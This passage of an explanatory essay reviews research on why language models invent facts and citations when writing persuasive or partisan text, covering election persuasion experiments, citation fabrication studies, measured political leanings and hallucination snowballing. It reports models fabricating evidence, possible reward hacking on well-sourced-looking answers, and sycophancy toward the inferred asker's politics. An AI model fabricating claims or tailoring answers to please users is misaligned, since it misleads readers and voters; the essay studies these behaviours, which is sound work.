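The peer review also led the researchers to change two descriptions. They had written that they instructed the chatbot to be accurate, and corrected this to "fact-based", the wording in the prompt. They also labeled the accuracy analyses as post hoc, meaning they had not committed to them before collecting the data. The post hoc label hardly matters for a gap as large as the American one, but it is more of a reason for caution about the smaller differences between models in Canada and Poland.

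### What could cause the gap

Lin and colleagues never asked the models neutrally which candidate was better. We can therefore only infer that the models were arguing for their disfavored side when they argued for Trump, based on other research that places most models left of center. That inference is reasonable for Harris and Trump but weaker for Carney and Poilievre, and there is almost no evidence of which side the models favor on psychedelics. If the chatbot had no leaning on the ballot question, the lack of a gap is what the disfavored-side view predicts. If it favored legalization, anyone who holds that view would have to explain why arguing against legalization caused no extra errors.

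Even if the models did favor Harris, the leaning may not have caused the errors. There may have been fewer true points to make for Trump on the topics participants chose. This would fit the variation between contests, since the true evidence could heavily favor one candidate in one race and be about even in another race or on a ballot question. But nobody measured how much true evidence each side had, let alone held it constant, so this explanation could fit many different results.

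Another possibility is that models repeat falsehoods that were already in circulation. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suggests this in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. If the internet contains many more inaccurate right-leaning claims than left-leaning ones, he argues, models trained on it will absorb that imbalance. According to the article, right-leaning politicians and members of the public tend to share more inaccurate information online than those on the left.

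On this account, the models aren't inventing much. A false claim in a pro-Trump message should usually be traceable to an earlier article or post, whereas an invented survey would have no such source. Removing false claims from the training text might reduce repeated falsehoods but do little about invented surveys. Lin and colleagues did not trace the errors to their sources, so Rand's suggestion remains a conjecture.

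The leaning might also cause errors directly. Suppose training has made pro-Harris statements more probable than pro-Trump ones. A prompt that demands a case for Trump then makes the model write statements to which it assigns lower probability. Those should be wrong more often if the model's probabilities roughly track the truth. But in that case, pro-Trump statements may have been less probable because fewer of them were true, which makes this explanation harder to distinguish from the one about thin evidence.

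It's also unclear whether the left-leaning prior Wang and colleagues propose would produce these results. If a model's errors still leaned left when it argued for Trump, some of its false statements should hurt Trump, even in messages meant to help him. A shortage of true evidence should instead produce false statements in Trump's favor. The accuracy scores don't show which explanation is right, because the checker rated each message's accuracy without recording which candidate its errors helped.

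## The case that invention follows the demand for evidence

The demand view links a model's errors to how much evidence the prompt asks for, whereas both views covered so far link them to the model's leaning. A heartfelt op-ed may contain few checkable claims and therefore few false ones, while one that must include ten statistics with sources may well contain some fakes, whichever side the columnist wants.

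David Rand argues in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot asked for more and more facts will use up the good ones and start adding worse ones. He was talking about a second, much larger persuasion study that he helped run.

### Nearly half a million checked claims

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 models. The model tried to persuade each participant to adopt one of 707 stances on British political issues such as health care, housing and immigration.

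Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. One instructed the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence. Others instructed it to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values or draw out the participant's views before arguing, and a basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The prompt for facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt.

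It seems to have worked because it produced more claims. GPT-4o counted the checkable claims in every conversation, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with so few prompts the uncertainty is large (0.09 to 0.99).

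The researchers then had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Overall, 81% of the claims passed. The share was much lower when the most persuasive models received the information prompt.

| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
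| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

This strongly suggests that the demand for evidence affects how much models invent. Because the researchers chose the prompts at random, differences in topic or assigned side can't explain the drop.

The number of inaccurate claims rose more than the percentages suggest, because the models also made more claims overall. With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. If the figures were exactly 25 and 10, it made about 9.5 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 2.2, and about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 7.8, so nearly half of the 15 extra claims were inaccurate. This rough calculation fits Rand's explanation.

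The drop could also occur because a model that has to provide evidence makes more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. "Rents have gone up" is a safer statement than "rents rose by 14% in 2023", even for a model that knows a lot about rents. Both explanations fit the demand view, but only the first involves the model running out of facts.

### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of making models more persuasive, and only the one that detectably increased persuasion reduced accuracy. In that method, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the participant's mind. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The other method trained the models to imitate conversations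 that had worked well. It raised accuracy by 4.9 points but didn't make the models detectably more persuasive.

A routine update by OpenAI made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about the update for outsiders to determine the cause.

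The researchers found that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. That works out to almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, and it became no more persuasive. The model may have mostly failed to follow the instruction, or the ordinary prompt may already have been producing most of the falsehoods it was going to. Either way, inaccurate claims look like a by-product of making many claims.

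### Whether the errors favored a side

The study could in principle show whether the models made more errors for one side. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their preprint that they picked 15 broad areas of British politics. They then had GPT-4o generate six topics within each area and four stances on each topic, two liberal-leaning and two conservative-leaning. They combined these with stances based on topics from the polling company YouGov, then removed any that were unclear or awkward.

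However, the article's main text does not report accuracy separately for liberal and conservative stances. Science News writes that right-leaning bots are more prone to misinformation, but it covers this study and the election experiments together and doesn't name its source for this claim. The likely source is the election experiments, which found such a gap.

Without a breakdown by side, we can't tell whether GPT-4o's 16-point drop in accuracy was 16 points for both sides or, say, 28 for one and 4 for the other. Equal drops would support the pure form of the demand view, while unequal drops would mean that the request for evidence exposed some other difference between the sides.

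Even a breakdown would leave some doubt, because two liberal and two conservative stances on housing may not be opposite answers to the same question, and one pair might be easier to support. The researchers also didn't measure which stances each model favored.

### Why quantity is rewarded

In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, were still 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters.

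The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when given the information prompt. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, the number fell to about 12, and their advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then, disappeared.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. If only true claims persuaded people, we would expect the second figure to be higher. These are averages for whole groups, so they are weak evidence about any single conversation, and 13 is a small number. But the participants' own ratings also suggest that inaccurate claims can persuade. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the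 persuader had "lied or made things up".

This suggests how the demand for evidence could affect a model's training. If people can't tell true claims from false ones and respond well to a large number of claims, training on their reactions will reward models for making more claims, whichever side those claims support. This is still a conjecture, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied finished models and did not train any on people's reactions.

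The experiment can't compare sides, because everyone who argued about an issue argued for the same preset stance. The debaters had also picked the ten stances they expected to argue best, so the study shows little about what models do when they have to argue for a position with little support.

### How often models fabricate citations

Citations provide a cleaner test than claims about politics because a paper either exists or doesn't. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four academic fields and collected 69,557 citations. The share Naser could not match to a real work ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

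These rates depend heavily on how exact a match has to be. When the rule allowed more differences in titles, authors and dates, the range narrowed to 9.3–23.8%, and the overall rate fell from about 42% to 17%. Many of the "fabricated" citations were apparently garbled versions of real papers, which are less serious than invented studies because a reader can often still find the paper.

Naser also put the same topics to the models without requesting references, and found no formal citations in any of 3,030 answers. He concludes that prompts cause fabricated citations. This is true in the limited sense that a model can't fabricate a citation if it gives none. The result doesn't show whether the models invented facts in those answers, because Naser did not check.

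A request for evidence also doesn't always lead to fabrication. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the requests for references. So the amount of invention depends both on what the user asks for and on how readily the model declines when it has no evidence to offer.

### What a request for citations does

Naboulsi kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt, because comparing different models can't show the effect of the request. He used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific research and medicine, in three groups of 300. The first was about well-known works that a competent model should be able to cite. The second was about real but obscure works, which other works had cited between 2 and 49 times. The third was about subjects Naboulsi had made up, and he checked that no similar work existed, so no citation could be correct.

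The main analysis covered three openly available models (two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of OLMo 2), each at four stages from the base model to the finished assistant. All twelve versions answered every question under four prompts:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a request for a long, thorough answer, but no mention of sources
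- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation

An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation. Answers with no citations counted as honest.

| Answers with a fabricated citation | Question alone | Citations requested | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

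The two changes differ by 47.8 points, and the difference was at least 42 points in each of the three fields. When asked for citations, the base models mostly stopped citing anything, so the fall among them doesn't mean that they were more careful. One of the three models Naboulsi added later, however, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations (72% of answers, up from 48%). With all fifteen models, the difference shrank to 41.5 points, but the rise among post-trained models stayed almost the same.

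The third prompt tests whether asking for citations increases fabrication only by producing longer answers, which have more room for mistakes. Asking for a long answer increased fabrication in post-trained models from 34% to 45%. Asking for citations raised it to 74%, another 28 points. (This gap was 13 points before Naboulsi corrected for fake citations that the first round of database checks had accepted as real.) So length accounts for some of the increase, but most of it comes from the request for citations.

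Asking for a second citation could produce most of the rise from 45% to 74% even if each citation remained just as reliable. If each citation independently has a 45% chance of being fake, an answer with two citations has a chance of 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, of containing at least one fake.

Naboulsi found that this explains much but not all of the effect. In the fifteen-model analysis, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that figure to 2.28. More fake citations are bad for the op-ed's reader either way, but the error rate by side is a share of claims, and a request for more evidence can increase the number of fakes much more than it increases that share.

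### A failed prediction

Naboulsi asked whether fake citations are a case of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a proxy for what its developers want while doing worse at what they actually want. Here, the proxy would be how well sourced an answer looks. He predicted that, if so, post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure works, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it, so the incentive to invent one is especially strong.

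The prediction that fabrication would rise more steeply for obscure works failed. On questions about those works, the fabrication rate rose from about 5% in base models to 57% in finished ones, but it also rose on the other questions, and not reliably less. The analysis of twelve models had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen models the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

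Most of the increase had appeared by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models learn to imitate example answers. The later stage of training on preferences added less. This timing also doesn't fit an explanation based only on human preferences.

Another test gives the idea some support. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, but gave it no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the finished assistant's answers higher than the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, close to chance. A grader that relied on such features would reward models for citing more, whether or not the works were real. This matches the finding that people respond to the number of claims, although a scoring model built for an experiment isn't evidence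 of how real developers grade answers.

Naboulsi answers his own question with "possibly, but not proven". The alternative is that post-trained models are just better at following instructions. When told to give two citations, they make up the rest if they can't recall two real ones. To separate these explanations, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

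On the demand view, a request for evidence leads to invention whether models learned to please graders or just to do as they are told. The difference matters for a remedy, because a developer could correct a bad reward, but making a model follow instructions less closely would make it less useful.

The exact percentages are less certain than the differences between prompts. An AI checker with web access judged most of the citations, and Naboulsi alone labeled a sample to check the results. The process caught 78% of the citations he considered fake, and he agreed with 78% of its "fabricated" verdicts. The study included no closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude, so it doesn't show how strongly they would respond to the same request.

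### Which side the fake citations support

None of these citation studies recorded which side of a dispute a false citation supported, and no other published study seems to have done so. Most of the questions in the citation studies weren't about disputes. The experiment with invented news headlines came closer, but it fixed in advance which conclusion the headlines should support and then sorted them by outlet.

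*Citing Less Critically* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It compared citation sentences from 1,746 scientific papers with versions that six models had filled in. People cited a work as support 21% of the time and as a contrast 19%. Five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than people did, up to 41% for GPT-5.1, and all six wrote fewer contrasting ones. This fits the demand view, since most of the models added support for whatever text they were completing. But the study measured how models used citations, not whether they invented them, and the models may have had no preference about the papers' arguments.

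### Why the same request can affect two sides differently

The demand view explains a lot about how much models invent, but by itself it can't explain why messages for Trump were so much less accurate than messages for Harris when both came from the same prompt. The most natural explanation is a difference in how much real evidence the model can recall for each side.

Citation studies show that fabrication rates can vary greatly by subject. Naser used the same wording for four academic fields, changing only the subject. The models fabricated 27% of their citations on artificial intelligence and language processing, but 50% of those on structural engineering, which has fewer papers freely available online. He also cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% of those on less familiar disorders.

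The minimum-wage example shows how the demand for evidence and its supply interact. Suppose that a model can recall thirty real findings that support an increase and eight that count against it. The model uses all of these that suit its conclusion, then invents any more it needs.

| Findings requested for each side | Invented in favor of the increase | Invented against the increase | Gap (points) |
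|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 30 | 0% | 73% | 73 |
| 100 | 70% | 92% | 22 |

The gap in invented evidence between the two sides comes entirely from the difference in how many real findings the model has for each, but its size depends on how many findings the request asks for. If the request is small, there is no gap because the model has enough real findings for both sides. The gap narrows again when the request is so large that the model runs out of real findings for both.

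This complicates the comparison between the election experiments. Researchers told the chatbot to be fact-based in the American presidential experiment but didn't mention facts in the prompt for the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics. The two sides in Massachusetts may have been equally accurate because the evidence was balanced, or because the chatbot didn't need much of it. Researchers could test this by requesting different amounts of evidence for both sides of the same question. If a gap in accuracy appeared as the requests grew, that would suggest that one side had less evidence available. If the sides differed even when the model needed only one or two well-known facts for each, the model's leaning would be a more plausible explanation than a shortage of evidence.

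## Whether models have conclusions they favor

The drift view and the disfavored-side view both predict a model's errors from the side it favors, but neither the drift experiment nor the election experiments measured which side that was. The favored side is inferred from other research on models' politics, and the findings of that research depend heavily on how researchers question the models.

### How to measure a leaning

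Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model that supports a minimum-wage increase in one run may oppose it in the next. Repeating the question shows how often the answer changes, but only if the randomness stays on. Researchers often turn it off so that others can reproduce their results, and then a model that gives "yes" a 51% probability will say "yes" practically every time.

The wording also has to vary, because repeating the same question can't show whether the answer depends on how it is phrased. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* tested 239 policy statements in six versions each: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. Running each version 30 times with each of 12 instructions gave 2,160 answers per statement. The average score ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means the model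 keeps switching sides.

The negated versions matter because some models tend to agree or disagree with almost anything. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), models voted on 48 Swiss referendums, and Grok 4.20 rejected 45. It voted against progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate, so its answers were very consistent but showed no preference for either side.

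Many tests also make models choose a side, since models often reply that both sides have a point. Forcing a choice makes the answers easy to count, but a model may pick a side it would never take in ordinary writing.

There is no standard for how consistent a model's answers must be to show that it favors a conclusion. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models on disputed American issues, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Five models covered all 107 issues, and the other four covered ten on which those five disagreed. For each issue, a model answered six neutral wordings of the question, 15 times per wording. In 38.6% of the 575 combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the answers favored the same side. By that strict threshold, models had leanings in many cases but not in most.

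A model may give two answers equally consistently but hold one more firmly than the other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared statements to which a model assigned equal probability, and found that its stability measure usually identified which probabilities would change more when the model was repeatedly challenged.

### Debates on 145 questions

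*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the experiment that the disfavored-side view requires, because it measured each model's leanings before making the model argue. It used 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Another 50 were disputed questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

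Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times and had to take a clear stance. A model's most frequent answer counted as its own side. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model was inconsistent, which left 145 questions.

The filter removed more than half of the questions, which could happen even if each model was consistent on most of them. If the four models failed independently, each would need to be inconsistent on only about 17% of the questions to eliminate that many. But the filter also kept some very easy questions, including whether a judge should accept a bribe.

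Next, each model chose a side to defend before a judge described as likely to disagree with the model's own side. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched when the judge wasn't described. They were told to win the judge over, and agreeing with the judge is a sensible way to do that, so the switching doesn't show that their leanings were weak.

The models then debated each other over three rounds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners. The researchers told it to be objective and did not have it play the judge from the description. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own side. They also won more often on their own side when they had no opponent and only answered the judge's questions.

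This might mean that models argue less well for a side they disfavor, but the judge, Haiku, may have favored the same side as the models. In the main debate format, Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and orders of argument, and on average picked the same side 84.5% of the time. If Haiku also favors the view that judges shouldn't take bribes, every model will look more persuasive when it argues against bribery.

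A separate comparison gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question. It more often preferred the argument against the model's own side, rating it more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (facts, data, statistics or concrete examples).

Carro and colleagues conclude that models tend to cite more evidence when they argue against the side they favor. The models might be inventing material to make up for a weak case, or they might just be including more real examples. The study can't tell which, because nobody checked the facts and an invented statistic could raise the score as much as a real one. The researchers compare the result to human lying, which often produces longer and more elaborate stories, but doubt the comparison fully applies to AI.

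### Left of center on average

On political questions, models lean left in most tests. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The perceived slant was four times as strong for OpenAI's models as for Google's, which on average were indistinguishable from neutral.

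Models usually favor one political side when they answer questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the questions, and on 70% to 77% of the 500 questions that divided the parties most. So even on those 500, assuming that a model favors the Democratic side would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

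In Barmettler's Swiss experiment, the models' apparent politics depended on how he measured them. He had 66 models complete Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, with questions such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The models' positions were close together and, as a group, to the left of the average member of parliament. But when eight leading models voted on the referendums, their votes mostly matched the recommendations of centrist and center-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

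One explanation Barmettler offers is that left-wing parties more often support change. A model may agree with a progressive principle but reject a specific bill once its costs are visible, which would move its votes toward the center. Some models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome 98% of the time.

Language also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only half. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) is a larger test of wording and format, which tried 300 configurations of a popular political quiz on eight models in 14 languages. Most models scored as left-leaning and libertarian on average, but the instructions, the language and the answer format strongly affected the result.

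The leaning also varies by topic. In the experiment with 2,160 answers per statement, models generally supported environmental protection and a larger welfare state, but most had only a very weak stance on law and order.

### Where the leaning comes from

Models may favor some conclusions because of their training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared the positions in models' training documents with the positions the models took on eight policy issues. The correlation averaged 0.88, and it was already above 0.9 for OLMo 3 before any post-training. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and none shows that changing the text would change the model's positions.

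Post-training is the other main possible source of models' political lean. The same research found that OLMo's post-training data contained less political material than its pretraining data, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6 to 1 in the example answers and 4 to 1 in the preference data, compared with about 2 to 1 in pretraining. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which analyzed 88,110 responses from 11 models, found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left than models without that training, although many of its measurements were unstable.

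Evidence on geopolitics points more strongly to post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared base models with finished ones from seven developers. For six of the seven, post-training moved the answers toward the developer's country or region, while the base models were often much more neutral. The two explanations are compatible, since post-training could strengthen some leanings a model already has and add others.

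Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training a model to be harmless and honest must push it left. He writes that avoiding harm and treating people fairly are central to progressive ethics, and that honesty requires accepting the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change. He did not test this philosophical argument, and the centrist referendum votes are some evidence against his claim that the result is inevitable.

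A model's size may also affect how far left it leans. In *Large Means Left* (2025), Exler, Schutera and colleagues tested a few openly available models on a German voting-advice questionnaire. On a scale where 100% is the far left of the parliament, the smallest models averaged 9% left of center, the mid-sized ones 14% and the largest 22%. But the sample was small, and Barmettler cites other research in which size did not predict a model's position.

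The cause of a model's leaning affects how we should interpret its errors. If the leaning comes from the training text, the model will often also know more about the favored side, which is an assumption of the disfavored-side view. If honesty training led the model to take a side by following the evidence, extra errors for the other side may only reflect that side's weaker case. Post-training could change a leaning without adding much knowledge, so comparing error rates before and after it might help separate the effects of leaning and knowledge, if researchers could also account for everything else that post-training changes.

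### Answers that move with the arguments supplied

A model's leaning might also change too easily to have much effect. Triedman and Shmatikov added human-written arguments to their neutral questions. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time when given arguments against it.

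Adding a single argument sometimes changed most of a model's answers. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, all of its answers opposed the law. When the researchers added one argument in favor, only 6.7% did. Without arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83% of its answers, but it stopped refusing when given even a balanced set of arguments.

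Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that models are "open-minded" on most issues, but their scores suggest that models resist opposing arguments more than this implies. They score models from 0 to 100, where 100 means that a model completely reversed its stance in every condition, even those in which most of the arguments supported that stance. A model whose initial answers all took the same side, and which then always followed the majority of the arguments, would score only about 33. The five models tested on all the issues scored between 5 and 7. These scores are low partly because models had no strong stance to reverse on some issues, but models must also have kept many of their stances. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) similarly reports that opposing arguments reversed some political stances but hardly moved others.

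These results suggest that a model's leaning, meaning the side it takes when the prompt contains no arguments, may poorly predict what it does once it has documents to read. They don't show that models lack leanings, which can still appear when someone asks for an op-ed without supplying any sources.

### Whether models answer to please the questioner

An apparent leaning could also be sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this by adding either the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or a version naming a progressive Democrat to the 500 most partisan questions.

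| Who is asking | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. With a conservative asker, every model moved from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones.

The conservative sentence had about eight times as much effect as the progressive one on the researchers' main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers. They suggest that models already assume a left-leaning asker when the prompt doesn't identify one. To check, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the questions. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models chose the option most typical of Democrats 75% of the time, close to the 87% for the progressive asker. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models nearly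 always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

These numbers could have other explanations. A model that already gives Democratic answers to three-quarters of the questions has little room to move left. If we take the middle of each range in the table, the progressive sentence moved the models about 58% of the way to 100% Democratic answers and the conservative one moved them about 61% of the way to zero, so relative to the room available, the two effects are almost the same size. Also, a model asked what someone wants to hear may name the answer it was going to give anyway.

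The best evidence that a real leaning remains comes from a smaller test in the same study, in which the researchers described the asker as a student doing homework, a retiree or an ordinary American. The student description made almost no difference. The other two moved the answers slightly to the right, by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican description did. If the left lean were mostly an attempt to please academics, it should have shrunk much more when the asker was described as a retiree. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under ordinary test prompts, but they object to treating it as a fixed trait that holds for every user.

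Sycophancy could explain the results of the drift experiment more easily than those of the US election experiment. In the election experiment, participants explained their views to the chatbot, but it was randomly assigned a candidate to support. The pro-Trump and pro-Harris conversations therefore involved similar mixes of people, so flattery of individual users can't easily explain the gap in accuracy. The prompts in the drift experiment didn't say who was asking. If models treat an unidentified reader as liberal, their mistakes about the news could lean left to suit that reader. Repeating the experiment with a self-described conservative asking the questions would show whether the mistakes then lean right.

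### Whether a leaning requires a motive

People often make errors that favor the side they are loyal to. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means processing information to reach a conclusion one already wants. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same.

Ten models from five companies took part in repeats of four political studies from 2013 to 2016, which originally had a combined 8,558 human participants. The topics included an energy law, fracking, oil drilling, immigration and tax cuts. In one of the original studies, some participants were told that they would have to justify their party affiliation, which moved their opinions closer to their party's position. In others, researchers varied how polarized an issue seemed, or warned participants about politicized science. The models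 received the same information and questions as the human participants, without a persona (a description of a person to imitate).

If models reacted as people do, the conditions that raised people's support for a policy would also have raised the models' support. The researchers measured this match with a correlation, which can run from −1 to 1 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.53 across the models and studies. Most of the values were weak, and many were missing because models often declined to give an opinion. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in the analysis of all four studies.

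The result is a good reason not to assume that findings about partisan people apply to chatbots. But a model without a persona has no party affiliation to justify, so it isn't surprising that a reminder of party loyalty had little effect. Pate and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models did show signs of motivated reasoning after researchers gave them political identities. However, when they described the participants' demographics to some of the models in one of their own studies, those models did not reproduce the human pattern.

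The replication also measured opinions and ratings of arguments, and did not check whether the models made false claims, so it doesn't show whether a stable leaning skews their errors. A model could invent more support for a higher minimum wage just because its training made such statements more probable, even if it doesn't want that conclusion to be true. The replication also didn't test whether a model writes reasons to fit an answer it has already given, which could happen even on questions where it has no stable leaning.

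## Whether committing to an answer produces false support for it

A model may also invent evidence for a side simply because it has just taken that side. This could happen because language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything already written, including the model's own words, affects which token comes next.

Suppose someone asks a model whether a city should raise its minimum wage, and it starts with "Yes" in half of its runs and "No" in the other half, so it favors neither answer. In the text it learned from, "Yes" is usually followed by reasons in favor. Once the model has written "Yes", it is therefore more likely to cite a survey showing lower staff turnover than one showing job losses. If it can't recall a suitable survey, it may make one up. In the runs that start with "No", the made-up survey would show job losses.

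A model may also be committed to an answer before it writes anything, if its internal state already makes that answer much more likely than the other.

### The factors of 9,677

Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Answering these takes several steps, but both models began their replies with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time.

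GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40%, and both defended their wrong answers with specific false claims. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In fact, 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when it checked them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. This suggests that a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these errors. However, every claim in the check was false, so a model that tended to reject claims regardless of whether they were true would also have scored well.

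The models did much better when the prompt told them to think step by step before answering. They got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. An early mistake in the reasoning seems to have the same effect as a wrong first word.

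Reasoning first is less likely to help with the op-ed, because the columnist's prompt has already fixed the conclusion.

### Whether one false claim leads to another

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured snowballing in longer answers. Four Qwen3 models, ranging in size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote factual answers to prompts on 401 topics. Claude, with web search, split each answer into claims and labeled each one supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then calculated the relative risk, which is the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim divided by the rate after a supported one. A relative risk of 1 would mean that the previous claim made no difference.

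| Model | Relative risk, all answers | Relative risk, mixed answers | Unsupported after a supported claim (mixed) | Unsupported after an unsupported claim (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.28 | 1.08 | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.93 | 1.40 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.25 | 1.54 | 39% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.85 | 1.71 | 29% | 50% |

Chakrabarti looked separately at "mixed" answers, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim. A model that knows nothing about a topic will make one false claim after another, even if none of them causes the next. Excluding answers that were entirely supported or entirely unsupported removes the clearest cases of this pattern. In the mixed answers, the relative risk was lower for every model but still above 1.

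This control is only partial, because mixed answers can still differ greatly in difficulty. If 80% of the claims were false in half of the mixed answers and 20% in the other half, and no claim affected the next, then across all of them a claim would be false 68% of the time after a false claim and 32% of the time after a true one. Differences in difficulty alone would thus produce a relative risk of about 2.1 without snowballing, which is higher than any of the measured values for mixed answers.

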